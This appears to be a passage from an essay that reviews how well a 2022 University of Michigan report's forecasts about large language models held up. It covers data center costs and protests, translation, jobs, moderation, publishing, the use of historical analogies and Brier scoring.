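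**Data centers.** Voters' anxiety about utility bills has put pressure on both parties, according to *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers* (Datoc and Green, 2026). The House passed a bill to shield consumers from data centers' energy costs, but a Senate Democrat blocked it for not going far enough, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power capacity for 2025–26 to data centers. In Louisiana, a new rule could leave other customers paying more than half the cost of powering a data center, according to *Louisiana's New Policy Allows Even More Data Center Costs to be Passed to Ratepayers* (Arbaje, 2026).

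The team based its forecast about protest on the oil and gas industry. More than a dozen states had passed laws to protect "critical infrastructure" from pipeline protesters, and in 2018 officers in Louisiana used one to arrest three people in a canoe and a kayak. The team expected the US government to give data centers the same status. Britain gave its data centers that status in 2024. In Congress, a bill called the Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act could let companies that own data centers keep anti-drone weapons, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

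By early August 2026, American police had arrested at least 37 data center protesters that year, according to Morales (2026) in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting against data centers*. Those arrested were mostly peaceful and had broken what the article calls "petty rules", so the arrests don't show that the pipeline laws have spread to data centers. Sledge and Biddle (2026) report in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* that Philadelphia police have also searched social media for posts against AI data centers. Local officials have faced threats too, as Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

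But the protests have worked far better than the team expected. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and the industry fears other states will do the same, according to Long and Webb (2026) in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*. By August, more than 100 local governments had passed bans or restrictions, blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion in projects, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. Voters approved over 40 more local measures in November. Legislators have also become less eager to attract data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that 11% of recent bills on data centers offered new or larger incentives, down from 32% in an earlier set.

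The analogues help explain the mistake, since the team studied pipelines and mines whose opponents mostly lost. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) point out in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that most data centers are on private land and need state or local approval. Residents can therefore stop them through a town council or a ballot. The report's narrower claim, that marginalized communities would have less say than others, may still be right, because national totals don't show whether poor towns win as often as rich ones.

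**Translation.** The report's summary says LLMs were unlikely to translate well "even to and from English and Chinese", and its science chapter predicts that researchers will try them for translation and then give up. By 2024, general-purpose LLMs were among the best systems in most language pairs at the field's main annual competition, the Conference on Machine Translation. Languages with little digital text still get worse results, so the team was right about who would benefit least. But it wrongly assumed that a model needs a large share of its training text in a language to translate it well.

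The evidence on jobs is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark through 2024. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both studies cover weaker systems than those of 2026, so neither settles the question.

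Social media companies still employ human moderators, although TikTok announced plans in 2025 to cut hundreds of British moderation and safety jobs as it relied more on AI. The claim that LLMs would eliminate this work appears only in the report's summary. The full chapter instead uses moderation to predict that workers in poorer countries would do the most disturbing jobs that LLMs create. That was a good forecast. In January 2023 Time reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text.

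Some workers began resisting AI soon after the report came out. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI, and video game performers struck over AI from 2024 to 2025. But a forecast that some workers would resist a technology that threatens their jobs was almost certain to come true.

**Science.** Elsevier and other publishers now sell AI research assistants, but at least some of these run on models licensed from technology companies. Wiley and the owner of Taylor & Francis both sold their texts to AI developers in 2024. The team had thought publishers were less likely to do this, because it would make the contents available to everyone.

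*Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's reviews mentioned novelty about a tenth as often as human reviews did. This supports the team's view, but GPT-4 is now an old model. Scientists are using LLMs more but trusting them less. In a 2025 Wiley survey, 84% of researchers used AI, up from 57% a year earlier, and the share worried about inaccurate output rose from 51% to 64%.

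**Concentration.** Training a leading model still takes resources that few organizations have, but the leading developers have changed. The major developers named in 2022 include neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model in January 2025 for anyone to download. A university can now adapt such a model without paying to train one, which weakens the team's argument that outsiders would depend on the largest companies.

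### What the report missed

The report describes systems that generate, summarize and translate text and hold conversations. It does not anticipate agents, which use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The team could have raised the subject when it discussed the Boeing crashes, in which a system acted on the planes' controls without the pilots' instruction, but it used the case only to show how companies deflect blame.

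Okerlund and colleagues also did not anticipate AI that makes discoveries. They expected LLMs to have their greatest effect on fields that analyze text, such as the digital humanities. In the code of conduct they warned that LLMs "replicate the past", and in the chapter on science they doubted that a model trained on old texts could evaluate new ideas. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their proofs weaken that reasoning, although recognizing which new work matters is a different skill from proving a theorem.

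These omissions point to a limit of the method. Old cases can show how people respond to a machine with known abilities, but they are little help in predicting what abilities the machine will have. The team acknowledged that some future uses would be "difficult or impossible to predict".

### What the analogies added

Many of the report's warnings were already in print. The best-known source was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Google had tried to stop Gebru, then one of its researchers, from publishing it without major changes. The paper warned that LLMs used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudice from training data too large for anyone to check, and produced fluent text without understanding it. It also argued that the people most exposed to climate change would gain least from the models. Later that year, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues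 at DeepMind listed 21 risks in *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, including damage to the quality of jobs.

The analogies were most useful when they led the team to look beyond the model to the institutions around it. *Stochastic Parrots* discusses energy mainly in terms of emissions and cost. TAP asked who would live beside the data centers, how they would object and how the police would respond, and by 2026 these had become major political questions. TAP's forecasts about publishers and plagiarism detection are similarly specific.

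The analogies added less on bias, because researchers had already measured it in GPT-3. Even on data centers, ordinary research deserves some of the credit, since residents of Quincy and of The Dalles, Oregon, were already complaining. The pipeline cases produced the partly correct forecast about criminalized protest, but they also encouraged the mistaken belief that protest would fail.

### Forecasts without dates or probabilities

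The verdicts above can't be turned into a meaningful success rate. Choosing eleven different forecasts would change the result, and some of the eleven were much easier to get right than others. The forecasts also have no deadline, so one marked "wrong so far" may be "borne out" in 2035.

The report's wording makes scoring harder still. It says variously that publishers "will", are "likely" to, "might" and "could" construct their own LLMs. A reader can't tell whether the team thought the chance was 90% or 40%. If the report had given probabilities, readers could have graded the whole set of forecasts with a standard measure called the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When an event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 40% forecast scores 0.16, so the measure penalizes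 overconfidence.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested how accurately experts could use analogies to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Experts using their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator derived a forecast from their answers by a fixed rule. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

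The results support using analogies, but they apply only loosely to TAP. Predicting one decision from a short list is a better-defined task than predicting how a technology will change society. Unlike the experiment, TAP does not rate the similarity of its cases or use a rule to combine them. Its researchers mostly know the cases from reading, and they work as a team, which did not improve accuracy in the experiment. TAP could adopt the ratings with little extra work. A low similarity rating for a pipeline and a data center might have made the team less certain that local opposition would fail.

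### STPP's later positions on AI

In September 2025 STPP announced that it does not use generative AI to create text or images for its publications. It also tries not to publish AI-generated work by others. But a March 2026 brief in the University of Michigan's list of STPP publications advises case managers at a Michigan social service agency that AI may help with administrative tasks if they use it carefully.

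STPP wrote about data centers again in a November 2025 brief, which covers the tax incentives that attract them and their effects on communities. In March 2026, it published a guide to electric utilities that explains which policy reforms are open to local communities. Both are for people who may have a say in what gets built. The 2022 report had given this group little chance of success.
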